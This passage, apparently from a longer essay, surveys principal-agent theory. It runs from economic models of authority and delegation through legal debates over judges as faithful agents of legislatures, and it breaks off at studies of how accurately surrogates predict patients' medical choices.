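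Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, asked when it is rational to accept authority in this sense. He compared two contracts. Under a sales contract, the parties fix the task and the price in advance. Under an employment contract, they fix a wage and a set of permitted tasks, and the employer picks a task once she knows what she needs.

Suppose the housekeeper hires a man for a day. Fetching the shopping is worth 10 to her. Polishing the silver is worth 18 if guests are coming and 4 if they aren't. Guests come one day in four, and she won't know until that morning. The man counts the effort of either job as a loss of 3. If they agree on shopping in advance, they gain 10 − 3, or 7, between them. If she can choose on the day, the work is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18, or 12, on average, so they gain an average of 9.

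Now suppose the second job is sweeping the chimney, which is worth the same to her as polishing but costs him 13. She will still order it when guests are coming, because his wage is fixed and she gains 8 by switching him from the shopping. If he foresees this, he will want a wage that covers his average cost of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 13, or 5.5. That leaves a joint gain of only 6.5, so they do better to leave the chimney out of the contract.

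Adding a task to the permitted set is therefore worthwhile if, on the occasions when the employer would order it, her average gain exceeds the worker's average extra cost. Her gain is 8 for both tasks, while his extra cost is nothing for the silver and 10 for the chimney. Authority is most useful when the employer is unsure what she will need and the worker doesn't much mind which task he does.

MacLeod (2000), in *Complexity and Contract*, restates the model and qualifies it. If the two can renegotiate in the morning, a sales contract works as well as authority, because the housekeeper can offer the man a new deal to polish the silver. Authority has an advantage only if they lack the time to renegotiate or would find it hard to agree. But MacLeod points out that when there is no time to renegotiate, there may be no time to give orders either. Firefighters, surgeons and teachers often have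 to respond to events before anyone can direct them.

### Why workers obey, and when they don't

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that employers have no special authority. In a passage that Schlicht quotes in *Consistency in Organization*, they compared telling an employee to type a letter with telling a grocer to sell one brand of tuna. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, replies that a contractor can decline a job without breaking any agreement, whereas an employee who refuses breaks one and may lose his position.

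This threat works only if the job is worth keeping, so Raith finds that the employer has to pay a premium for obedience. Suppose an employee could save himself 10 by disobeying once, but would then be dismissed. If an obedient employee's job has a 90 per cent chance each week of continuing for another week, he can expect nine more weeks on average. The premium therefore has to be at least 10/9, or about 1.11, a week. The longer the job is likely to last, the smaller the premium can be.

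An employee who could easily find other work, or whom the firm would struggle to replace, has less to fear from disobeying. Raith reports a finding by Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2010) that a firm may need to give such employees more authority, since they might ignore its orders anyway. Wide discretion is therefore not always a sign of trust, which is a problem for Shapiro's proposal that an interpreter should be guided by how much trust a plan shows.

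People also disobey because they disagree about facts. In Eric Van den Steen's theory of the firm (2010), two people may have to work together on a project but have different beliefs about how best to run it. He concludes that a boss's authority goes together with ownership of the firm's assets and with weak performance pay.

Strong performance pay could undermine authority. Suppose a worker thinks the plan he has been given has a 40 per cent chance of success and his own plan has a 70 per cent chance. If he gets a bonus of 10 for success, obeying lowers his expected pay by 3, whereas under a fixed wage it makes no difference. The bonus makes him care about the result, as the employer intended, but he then acts on his own view of how to achieve it. Similarly, a servant who is convinced that oxtail makes a better dinner will find it harder to buy shin as ordered if the housekeeper tips him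 for good dinners.

### Working to rule

An organisation needs more than obedience from its employees to work. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) criticised economists for trying to explain organisations by incentives and contracts while neglecting authority, coordination and identification, meaning employees' tendency to take on the organisation's goals as their own. He pointed out that employees can drastically slow an organisation down by following its rules to the letter, which is why they do it during labour disputes. Taxi drivers in Paris have protested by together obeying every traffic regulation, bringing the city's traffic to a halt.

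The drivers in such a protest obey their orders but stop using their judgment about which rules matter at a given moment. Literal compliance can therefore be a way of withholding work, and an employer who wants more has to rely on employees to infer what she wants.

Longer rules would not help much. In MacLeod's example, a worker has ten tasks, each with two possible levels of benefit and two of cost. A complete contract would have to cover 4¹⁰ circumstances, or just over a million. If it costs one cent to consider each of them, the contract costs more than $10,000 to write. With fifteen tasks, it costs more than $10 million.

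Paying for measured results is also risky. MacLeod retells a story about Lincoln Electric, which tried paying its typists by the keystroke. One of them spent her lunch break hitting the same key over and over. She no doubt knew that the company wanted documents typed faster, but its pay scheme rewarded any keystroke.

Schlicht describes how an employee can come to do more than he is told, because each order sets a precedent for similar situations. For example, a foreman notices that a worker is idle every afternoon and sends him to help in another department. After enough afternoons, the worker goes without being asked and begins to see it as his duty. Schlicht thinks performance pay can weaken such duties, because a worker whose pay depends on his speed feels entitled to choose how fast he works.

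### An agent who knows more than the principal

In Simon's model, the employer finds out what is needed and the worker has to accept her order. In the standard models of delegation, which later economists developed, only the agent knows which situation they are in, and he knows what the principal would want in every possible one. He can therefore easily recover all of her intent. The difficulty is that he wants something slightly different, which team theory assumes never happens.

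This example uses the set-up in *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004). The owner of a firm has to decide how much to spend on a new plant, from nothing to £1 million. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere in this range, and only her manager knows what it is. He likes running large plants, so he always prefers to spend £100,000 more than the right amount. Both know this. With amounts in millions of pounds, each person's loss is the square of the difference between what the firm spends and what that person would prefer.

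If the owner decides alone, her best choice is to spend 0.5. When the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval and she picks the middle, her average loss is one-twelfth of the square of the interval's length. Here the length is 1, so her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If she asked the manager instead and believed exactly what he told her, he would add 0.1 to every figure. If she then subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that an agent in this position can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected some errors in the proof, but the result still holds.

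Suppose the manager reports only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at *a*. On hearing "low" the owner spends *a*/2, the middle of the low range, and on hearing "high" she spends (1 + *a*)/2. For his reports to be honest, he must be indifferent between the two when the right amount is exactly *a*. He would then like to spend *a* + 0.1, so this has to be halfway between her two choices:

*a* + 0.1 = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2]

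The solution is *a* = 0.3. The owner spends 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. The low range is 0.3 long and the high range is 0.7 long, so her average loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031.

The manager can't be any more precise than this. By the same reasoning, each range has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it, so three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2. The high range is longer because the owner has more reason to doubt the manager when he asks for a lot.

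He is vague even though he could state the exact figure, and careless wording isn't the reason. Both of them would be better off if she could believe an exact figure from him.

### Giving the agent a ceiling

If the owner lets the manager decide, he always spends 0.1 too much, so her loss is 0.1², or 0.010, a third of her loss when she asks him and then decides herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegating is generally better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In this example, full discretion is better if the manager's bias is less than about 0.29, the standard deviation of the right amount.

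The owner can do better still by restricting the agent's choices. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this option in 1977 and 1984, with the principal committing to a set of permitted decisions and the agent picking whichever he likes. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved the problem of which decisions to permit in 1991 for cases like this one, where every amount is equally likely.

The manager's bias is always upward, so the owner should set a ceiling, *c*. The manager will spend exactly *c* whenever the right amount is above *c* − 0.1. The best ceiling is the average right amount in those cases, which is halfway between *c* − 0.1 and 1. Setting *c* equal to that midpoint gives *c* = 0.9.

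When the right amount is below 0.8, which happens four times in five, the manager spends 0.1 too much and the owner loses 0.010. When it is between 0.8 and 1, he spends 0.9, the middle of that range, and she loses 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033, on average. Her overall average loss is therefore 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0087.

The same method gives her average loss when the manager's bias is larger.

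| Manager's bias | Owner decides alone | Owner acts on his report | Full discretion | Best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 (ceiling 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (ceiling 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (ceiling 0.7) |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 (ceiling 0.5) |

With a small bias, most of the benefit comes from letting the manager use what he knows, and the ceiling adds little. With a bias of 0.3, his reports are worthless and full discretion is worse than ignoring him, but a ceiling still lets her benefit from his knowledge. At 0.5 he always spends up to the ceiling, so in effect she decides alone.

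Alonso and Matouschek prove that a ceiling is best for many patterns of uncertainty, especially when the manager's bias is small. But if large amounts are rarely right and his bias is big enough, the owner should disregard him and choose the amount herself.

She also has to keep her promise not to interfere. When the manager chooses 0.5, she can work out that the right amount is 0.4, and she will be tempted to spend that instead. Alonso and Matouschek, borrowing a phrase from other economists, describe delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned". If she overrules him, she gains 0.010 once, but her managers will then give her only vague reports, which raises her loss by about 0.022 on every later decision. She should keep her promise as long as she cares about each decision at least 31 per cent as much as the one before it.

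An owner who can't make such a promise credible may do best to let the agent choose from a short list of options. Alonso and Matouschek give the example of a dean who lets a department make either two junior job offers or one senior offer. She doesn't let it make three junior offers, even in a year when the junior candidates are especially good.

Dessein found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives it up, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The type of decision matters too. In *Accept or Reject*, where the only choice is whether to go ahead with a project, an uninformed principal gets the same result from asking for advice as from delegating.

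The owner might also try to remove the manager's bias by paying him to spend less. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, found that a principal can use such payments to align an agent's interests fully with her own and then delegate to him, but that this is never her best contract. She would do better to pay less and accept slightly worse decisions.

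### Who bothers to find out

So far, the manager has known the right amount without having to investigate. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers an agent who has to investigate first. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An owner who knows nothing about a set of projects will usually approve whatever her manager recommends, for fear of choosing something worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps the right to overrule him.

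Suppose the project that suits the owner best would earn her 10, and the one the manager likes best would earn her 9 on average. She has an even chance of learning about the projects herself. If she can overrule him, he expects his work will often be wasted, so he investigates only hard enough to succeed 40 per cent of the time. She then earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 9 = 6.8.

If she gives him the final decision, he works harder and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When he finds nothing, he takes her suggestion if she has one. She earns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10, or 8.2. If he worked no harder, she would earn only 6.6, so the whole benefit of delegating comes from his extra effort. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, she also investigates less herself after giving up the decision.

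An owner with too much to do may get more initiative from her managers, because they know she has no time to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate may withhold information from his superior if their interests differ enough, because she could use it to overrule him.

Later work has complicated the case for delegation. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who can make the decision learns only what is best for himself. If he has to persuade someone else, he may learn things that are equally useful to both, because she would discount advice based only on what suits him. Ball and Gao (2024) find that a principal may want to forbid some intermediate decisions as well as very high ones. An agent who hasn't investigated would often choose something in the middle, so removing those decisions gives him a reason to find out more. When the effort of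 investigating falls within a certain range, the principal even prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none.

### A short order or a strict one

The owner's shortest useful instruction would be "Spend what the plant needs." A perfectly loyal manager would spend the right amount, and she would lose nothing. This is the case for relying on the duty of loyalty, and the duty doesn't have to work perfectly. If it only halved the manager's bias, to 0.05, the owner's loss under full discretion would be 0.0025, less than a third of the 0.0087 she loses with the best ceiling on a manager who feels no duty.

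But the duty is hard to enforce here, because only the manager knows what the plant needs. If he spends £600,000 when £500,000 would have been right, he can say he judged that the plant needed £600,000, and nobody can show otherwise. By contrast, anyone who reads the accounts can see whether he has spent more than £900,000. An agent with interests of his own gains from an instruction that many different actions would satisfy, so a principal who suspects him has reason to give him explicit terms she can enforce rather than rely on him to infer her purpose.

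If her suspicion is wrong, a ceiling of £900,000 raises her average loss by about 0.00033, because a loyal manager would spend more than that only when the right amount was higher. If the manager has a bias of 0.1, the ceiling lowers her average loss by about 0.00133. She therefore gains from it if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that he has this bias. If she trusts him more than that, she should set the ceiling higher. A ceiling of £1 million would never increase her loss, since the right amount is never more than that.

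The limit works only if the manager can't use his own judgment to override it. Suppose the right amount is £950,000. He knows the owner would want to spend that much if she knew what he knows, and some of the earlier arguments for departing from an order would apply. But if he may exceed the limit whenever he judges her purpose requires it, a biased manager will exceed it whenever he likes, and her loss goes back up to 0.010. She therefore has a reason to want the limit kept even when she would regret the result.

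Her wish for strict obedience can itself be recoverable. A manager who knows why she set the limit can infer that she wants him to follow it to the letter but interpret "what the plant needs" sensibly. If the plant needs £950,000, he should spend £900,000 and tell her that it needs more, although she may not believe him. The same words could call for a different response from a manager who knows she trusts him completely and meant £900,000 only as a rough estimate.

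Not all enforceable terms help the principal. The typist could exploit her pay because it depended on keystrokes, which anyone could count. Paying her that way gave her a new reason to do something useless, whereas a ceiling on spending takes away options that the manager would misuse. A limit also has to fit the agent's bias. If the owner set a minimum of £200,000, the manager would overspend even more when the plant needed very little.

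Agency law combines a general duty with a few strict limits, such as the rule that an agent may not sell his own property to his principal without her informed consent. A court can apply this rule without working out what she would have paid or whether he believed she wanted the property. Because the rule covers the most dangerous conflict of interest, she can safely keep the rest of his instructions short. Similarly, a housekeeper could tell her servant to buy whatever looks good, but nothing from his cousin's shop.

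Agents may also want enforceable terms, because principals can exploit gaps. MacLeod discusses a 1985 American case in which Northern Telecom dismissed a salesman named Wakefield shortly before he was due a commission on a large sale. The company argued that it owed him nothing because it could dismiss him at any time. The court held that this right did not release the company from its explicit promise to pay commission.

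An employee who uses his judgment to his own disadvantage usually has no such promise to rely on. A firefighter who takes a risk that no rule requires can't negotiate payment for it beforehand. MacLeod proposes that the employer pay a bonus when she judges that the employee has done well, and pay a penalty to somebody else if she refuses a bonus he thinks he deserved. The penalty removes her reason to lie about his performance. But she also pays it when her refusal is honest, so the arrangement works better the more often they would judge his work the same way.

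## Is a judge the legislature's faithful agent?

An owner can dismiss a manager who keeps overspending, but federal judges normally keep their posts for life however they read Congress's statutes. American lawyers still commonly describe judges as the legislature's faithful agents, who carry out the decisions of elected officials and set aside their own views of good policy. In *Judges as Honest Agents*, Easterbrook (2010), a federal appeals judge, argues that life tenure supports this description. In his view, judges receive tenure in exchange for promising to carry out the law, and it frees them from current public opinion so that they can be faithful to rules made in the past.

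Both main schools of statutory interpretation accept the faithful-agent theory. Textualists look for the meaning of the words Congress enacted, read in context, while purposivists prefer the reading that best advances the statute's purpose. They disagree about how judges can best respect the legislature's supremacy, especially when Congress probably didn't foresee the case (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

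The Supreme Court's decision in *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025) shows how the schools can reach different results. Karyn Stanley, a Florida firefighter with Parkinson's disease, retired early and lost most of the health insurance subsidy that the city gave to people who retired after 25 years of service. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects a "qualified individual", meaning someone who can do the job that she "holds or desires". Justice Gorsuch reasoned that because these verbs are in the present tense, the definition doesn't cover retired people who neither hold nor want a job. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought this reading ignored what Congress had set out to achieve. Each justice suspected that the other's method lets judges reach the results they like.

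### The housemaid and the rain barrel

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller has a judge defend purposivism in *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), a set of invented judgments. Four explorers trapped in a cave have killed and eaten a fifth to stay alive. Under the statute, anyone who wilfully takes another's life shall be put to death.

Justice Foster would acquit them. He observes that even the stupidest housemaid knows better than to obey an order to "peel the soup and skim the potatoes". If her master tells her to drop everything and come running, she also knows he didn't mean her to drop a baby she was pulling out of the rain barrel. Foster expects as much intelligence from judges. Courts already excuse killing in self-defence, though the statute doesn't mention it. He explains that the statute is meant to deter murder, and the threat of execution won't deter a man who would otherwise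 be killed on the spot. Foster thinks the same is true of starving men in a cave.

Justice Keen replies that nobody knows whether the statute has a single purpose, and that it may simply express a conviction that murder is wrong and should be punished. He also objects that judges have no business revising statutes, and that their habit of doing so had helped cause a civil war in Fuller's imaginary country. Better evidence of the legislators' purpose could answer the first objection, which is about recoverability. The second is about democratic authority and would stand even if Foster had got the purpose right.

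The housemaid's orders are also easier to interpret than the statute in the explorers' case. The first order contains an obvious slip, and any sane master would make an exception to the second for the baby. But sane legislators might well disagree about whether hungry people may kill one of their companions.

### A platoon commander with a bad radio

Posner (1986), in *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution*, compares the judge to a platoon commander in battle. An unexpected enemy pillbox blocks the platoon's advance. The commander can attack it head-on or go round it to the left, and he radios his superior for instructions. He hears "Go", but the rest is garbled, and he can't get through again.

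The officer doesn't know which route his superior chose, but he knows that his superior wanted him to get past the pillbox. Waiting for the radio to work would let the attack fail, so he should pick a route. Posner thinks judges are in the same position when a statute is unclear and they can't ask the legislators what they meant. They should obey clear orders, and otherwise ask what the legislators would have wanted them to do when communication failed.

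Posner denies that this lets judges do as they please. An officer who can't make out an order still has to follow the army's doctrine, even if he dislikes his superiors' goals. Likewise, a judge may have to help a statute succeed even if it only reflects the strength of an interest group. Posner therefore disagrees with Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, whose teaching materials of the 1950s told judges to presume that legislators were reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes. He thinks that presumption would make interpretation too easy, since judges would read every doubtful statute as requiring whatever they found sensible.

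A judge may know what legislators expected but not how far they wanted that expectation to control the law's meaning. When only men could vote, some states passed laws requiring jurors to be chosen from the list of eligible voters. After women got the vote, courts disagreed about whether they could sit on juries. The legislators certainly expected male jurors, but Posner thinks they probably cared mainly about tying jury service to the vote, since they could easily have written "men" instead.

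The pillbox example makes inaction look worse than it often is in law. The attack fails if the platoon waits, but when a court finds that a statute doesn't cover a dispute, other law or the parties' own arrangements may settle it well enough. In 1983 Easterbrook proposed that courts not apply a statute unless it expressly addresses the matter or tells judges to develop the law themselves. Posner replies that much legislation would then be obsolete within a few years, because legislators foresee so little. He regards the presumption against extending statutes as ideological.

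Understanding an order is also different from making it succeed. MacCallum's 1966 article *Legislative Intent* separates how a legislator expected people to understand his words from what he hoped to achieve with them. The legislator may have been right about how people would understand him but wrong about the results, because people who follow his rule exactly may not behave as he predicted. A judge who always reads a statute so that it achieves its purpose hides such mistakes, and may give the words a meaning the legislator never expected. Kent had the same choice when Georgia wanted good meat but would have sent him to the wrong shop for it.

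### What the other side got in return

Easterbrook accepts that a good sergeant or secretary avoids "empty-headed literalism", but he thinks such examples mislead because they involve one living principal, one agent and one goal. A legislature has many members with conflicting goals, and they may all have left office by the time a judge reads their statute.

Legislators also pass laws as packages. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed several Supreme Court decisions that had favoured employers, but it also capped damages and reversed some decisions that had favoured workers. Easterbrook says the parts that helped workers could not have passed without the parts that helped employers. A judge who read the caps narrowly because the Act's purpose was to help victims of discrimination would take back what one side had received for its votes.

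The legal scholar John Manning argued in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003) that an awkward limit in a statute may be a concession that somebody demanded in return for letting the statute pass. Outsiders usually can't tell such a limit from an oversight, so a judge who removes it to fulfill the statute's purpose may be undoing the compromise.

Posner is closer to this view than his example of the officer suggests. He criticises the Supreme Court's decision in *Moragne* (1970), about a longshoreman killed on a ship in Florida's waters. The Death on the High Seas Act let relatives sue over deaths on the high seas, and the Court relied partly on it to create a similar right nearer the shore. Posner complains that the Court in effect deleted "High" from the Act. He warns that if courts ignore a statute's limits, legislators can no longer win votes for a bill by pointing to its limits.

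The argument from compromise is partly about recoverability, since judges seldom know what each side gave up, and partly about democracy. Even if a judge could prove that most members would have preferred a broader law, those members didn't have the votes to pass one without the limit.

Easterbrook uses *Logan v. United States* to show how badly judges can guess what a legislature intended. A federal law lengthens sentences for people with certain earlier convictions, but ignores a conviction if the offender "has had civil rights restored". Wisconsin takes civil rights away for felonies but not for misdemeanours, which are less serious. A felon can therefore regain those rights and escape the longer sentence, but a person convicted of a misdemeanour can't, because they never lost them. In an earlier case, another court had asked what a sensible Congress would have done and treated people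 who never lost their rights like those who regained them. Easterbrook's court refused to do the same, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

Easterbrook points out that when Congress dealt with this problem directly, in a provision on domestic violence, it did not extend the exception to people who had never lost their rights. That is a good reason to avoid confident guesses. But Congress added that provision ten years after the one in *Logan*, so it is weak evidence of what the earlier Congress would have done. Easterbrook also insists that judges must follow the Congress that passed the law.

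### Three councillors and a toy car

These arguments assume that a legislature can have an intent. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle denied this in a 1992 article arguing that Congress is a "they", not an "it". He called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression" (quoted in Tan 2024, *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*). Members vote for the same bill out of conviction, ambition or deference to their constituents, and adding up their views may not produce a coherent collective view.

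Suppose three councillors must decide what to do about vehicles in H. L. A. Hart's park.

| | A toy car is a vehicle | The rule should exclude every vehicle | The rule should exclude toy cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brook | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent. Brook thinks toy cars are vehicles but wants the rule to let some vehicles in, and Cole wants to exclude every vehicle but doesn't count toys. Yet the majority views contradict each other. Most councillors think the rule should exclude every vehicle, most think a toy car is a vehicle, and most think the rule should let the toy car in. If the council then bans "vehicles", a judge who follows the majority on the first two questions will send the child home, and one who follows it on the third will let her play.

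Majorities can also have circular preferences, favoring a total ban over a partial one, a partial ban over none, and none over a total ban. The outcome may then depend on the order of the votes. Tan notes that this doesn't happen if the members' preferences fit on a single scale, such as left to right, because the middle member's choice then wins. He adds that the same mathematics applies to elections and to courts with several judges, so a lawyer who rejects legislative intent on this ground should also doubt that such a court can decide anything.

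Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that legal realists, pragmatists and even purposivists share textualists' doubts about group intent. In his account, they all think that Congress has no actual intention about the difficult questions that reach the courts. Australia's High Court has called legislative intention a fiction that "serves no useful purpose". *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (Lincoln's Inn, 2020) counts several other senior judges among the critics.

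*The Reality and Indispensability of Legislative Intentions* (Ekins and Goldsworthy, 2014) defends the concept of legislative intent. According to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, Richard Ekins thinks the sceptics defeat only a caricature in which legislative intent is a sum of individual intentions. Legislators put forward a proposal, vote on it by an agreed procedure, and afterwards believe they have made a law, even those who voted against it. For Ekins, the proposal means what a reasonable sole legislator would probably have intended by that text in that context. On this view, the councillors' private views about toy cars would matter much less than what their rule conveyed to all of them.

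Goldsworthy (2021), in *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism*, argues that textualists must rely on legislative intentions. Justice Scalia and Garner denied that legislatures intend anything beyond enacting the text, but they let judges use context and purpose to resolve ambiguities and correct drafting errors. It is hard to see how a judge could recognise an error without some idea of what the legislature meant to write.

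Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, find Ekins's sole legislator too detached from any real legislature, and ask how judges could discover what this imaginary person would intend. They propose treating the legislature as an agent in its own right, with commitments that survive changes of membership. Its intent in passing a statute depends on how the statute fits its other commitments, and may differ from what any member thinks or knows. Judges can study those commitments, but this account also ties the intent less closely to the people whom voters elected.

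Sometimes a more modest account of legislative intent is enough. Australia's parliament once amended its immigration law in response to a court decision, and the minister said the amendment would make the Act's own procedural requirements apply to all visa applications. Tan suggests that the majority who voted for it adopted that aim, even though many probably relied on the minister and had no detailed view of their own, much as a committee can leave its catering to one member. But a judge can recover an intent this way only on the points the minister addressed.

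### The Congress that passed it or the one in office

A private agent follows his principal's latest wishes once they reach him. In *Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2008) proposes that judges do something similar when a statute is unclear, by following the present legislature's "enactable preferences". These are what would become law if the legislature took up the question, given its committees, the president's veto and every other obstacle. Judges may infer them only from official action, such as later statutes or the decisions of government agencies. If official action doesn't reveal them, judges should turn to the preferences of the legislature that passed the statute.

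Elhauge claims that even the enacting legislature would want judges to follow the sitting legislature's preferences when a statute is unclear. Suppose each year's legislation eventually produces a hundred unclear points, spread over decades, and courts settle a hundred a year. If judges follow the enacting legislature, each year's legislators influence a hundred decisions, mostly after they have left office. If judges follow the sitting legislature, those legislators still influence a hundred decisions, but all while they are in office. Elhauge expects them to prefer the second arrangement. But legislators who gave something up to get a clause into a law may care more about that clause than about a hundred decisions on older statutes.

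A judge who follows the legislature's preferences won't always choose the reading it would be most likely to enact. In Elhauge's example, the chance that a legislature would enact the right-wing reading of a statute is 40 per cent, the moderate reading 25 per cent, and the left-wing reading 35 per cent. If missing by one step counts as an error of 1 and missing by two counts as 2, the right-wing reading has an expected error of 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 2, or 0.95. The expected error is 1.05 for the left-wing reading and only 0.75 for the moderate one, because the moderate reading can never miss by more than one step.

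Easterbrook was responding to a similar proposal by Eskridge, but his objections to following the sitting Congress also apply to Elhauge's. He argues that judges are bad at predicting what Congress will do. In 1977 Justice Brennan was sure that Congress would soon let consumers sue over price-fixing even if they had bought the goods through a middleman, and 33 years later it still hadn't. Easterbrook also suspects that a judge who is confident that Congress would enact something usually just favours it. Elhauge partly meets this point by insisting on official action.

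It does less to answer Easterbrook's constitutional objection. A bill becomes law only if both houses pass it and the president signs it or they override a veto, so legislators' opinions have no legal force by themselves. In a 1991 case, the winners of a civil rights suit wanted the losers to pay for their expert witnesses, under a law that mentioned only lawyers' fees. They argued that Congress would cover experts' fees if it considered the matter. As Easterbrook reads the decision, the Supreme Court held that judges had no authority to act on this prediction, and did not find the prediction itself wrong.

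Elhauge also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, as proof that judges already followed current preferences. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so that claim now describes American law less accurately. The argument that judges ought to follow those preferences doesn't depend on the doctrine.

### What the public could read

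An order to a servant mainly concerns the two people involved, but a statute binds strangers. Easterbrook argues that those strangers need to be able to predict what it requires so that they can obey it and plan their lives. Posner answers that a statute is directed at judges as well as the people it regulates. That gives judges a reason to work out what an unclear command means, but it doesn't help a citizen who couldn't have predicted their conclusion.

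If a judge could read the minds of everyone in Congress, and found that they had all meant a ban on "vehicles" in a park to cover pushchairs, the judge would know their intent. It would still be unfair to fine a father who had pushed his baby through the park, because he could read only the rule. For a similar reason, agency law protects outsiders by holding a principal to what she conveyed to them, even if she privately told her agent something different.

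Notice doesn't always support the literal reading, though. A federal law required holders of certain mining claims to register them each year "prior to December 31" or lose them. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the owners had registered on the 31st, and six justices held that this was too late. Posner calls it a hard case that those six thought was easy. Congress very probably meant the end of the year, much as the householder who wrote 3:00 a.m. meant the afternoon. Accepting the registration would not have trapped anyone, since people who took the words literally would have registered a day early. The better argument for the decision is that if courts had the authority to move this deadline by a day, they could also move other deadlines by much longer.

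### What kind of agent?

In the title of his 1997 response to Greenawalt, John Garvey asked whether housekeepers are like judges. One important difference is that a housekeeper's employer can give her a new order at any moment, while Congress can amend a statute for the future but can't tell a judge how to decide a case. DeMott treats a principal's power of control as essential to agency, so under the law's own test a judge is a "faithful agent" only metaphorically.

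Notice & Comment's *Faithful agent theories of interpretation* objects that the metaphor gives judges very little guidance, because agents differ in their powers. Estate agents and lawyers are both agents, but they may do quite different things for their clients. Government agencies are also supposed to interpret statutes faithfully, yet they may pursue their own policies in doing so. Calling judges agents therefore doesn't settle how much discretion they have. The answer has to come from the constitution, which textualists and purposivists were already arguing about.

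Comparisons with household agents can still help with the narrower question of how much power a vague instruction grants. In 2023 Justice Barrett imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to a distant amusement park for two days. Barrett thought that a reasonable babysitter would have expected much clearer permission for such a trip, and that judges should be equally wary when an agency claims sweeping power under vague words. Postell, in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, explains that this version of the major questions doctrine rests on a claim about what Congress intends, that it doesn't hide large grants of power. The argument depends on judges being able to recover that intent, so it fails if Congress often hands over big decisions in vague language.

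Staszewski, in *Statutory Interpretation as Contestatory Democracy*, doubts that judges should be agents at all. Language is ambiguous, legislators can't foresee much, and Congress has given agencies wide discretion, so courts can't simply carry out decisions that others have made. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Staszewski argues that democracy needs more than elections, because a majority can ignore everyone else. People must also be able to go before an impartial body to challenge what the government does to them. On this view, legislators write the law and judges edit it, checking that somebody has made a reasoned decision that considered the interests of the people affected.

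This is a challenge to the theory's account of democratic authority, and knowing more about what Congress wanted would not answer it. But an editor still has to know what the author decided. Staszewski agrees that when Congress has explicitly resolved a question, courts should ordinarily respect its decision, so his view differs most from the faithful-agent theory where courts can find no congressional intent to follow.

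Brudney (2013), in *Faithful Agency Versus Ordinary Meaning Advocacy*, instead accepts the faithful-agent theory and uses it against textualists. He argues that judges who rely on dictionaries are faithful to words rather than to Congress, which has shown that it doesn't value dictionaries in making law. Justices also choose among definitions quite subjectively. An agent who wanted to know what Congress meant would read the legislative history, such as committee reports. A servant would make the same mistake if he looked up "soupmeat" in a dictionary when he could have asked the cook what the housekeeper usually has.

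Textualists object that few members read committee reports and that Congress never votes on them. They can also argue that an ordinary citizen is more likely to own a dictionary than a committee report. Blatt (2001), in *Interpretive Communities*, suggests that the right reader varies, because some statutory questions belong to specialist officials, some to politicians and some to the general public. The general public seems the right reader for a rule about pushchairs, since parents have to understand it without help. In that case a dictionary is a useful guide to what the public was told, but that may not be what Congress wanted.

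## How well do agents recover what principals want?

Nobody can say how often judges recover what Congress intended, because the lawyers who would score them disagree about the answers. Researchers can run a cleaner test when they can question the principal, as they usually can with patients, army officers and people reading sentences aloud. They ask the principal what she wants, ask the agent what he thinks she wants, and count how often the two answers match.

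When an agent's answer doesn't match the principal's, the agent may have missed what the evidence showed, there may have been too little evidence for anyone to get it right, or the principal may have had no wish about the case until the researcher asked her. Only the first is a failure to recover something recoverable, but a plain count of wrong answers doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

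### Relatives who decide for patients

Relatives often have to make medical decisions for patients who are too ill to make their own. Doctors ask these relatives, called surrogates, to choose what the patient would have chosen, which is the patient's hypothetical intent. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, found that surrogates predict patients' choices correctly about two thirds of the time, compared with the half that random guessing would get right on yes-or-no questions.

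The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. In one scenario, the patient imagines that a major stroke has left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. She says which treatments she would want, and the surrogate separately predicts her answers.

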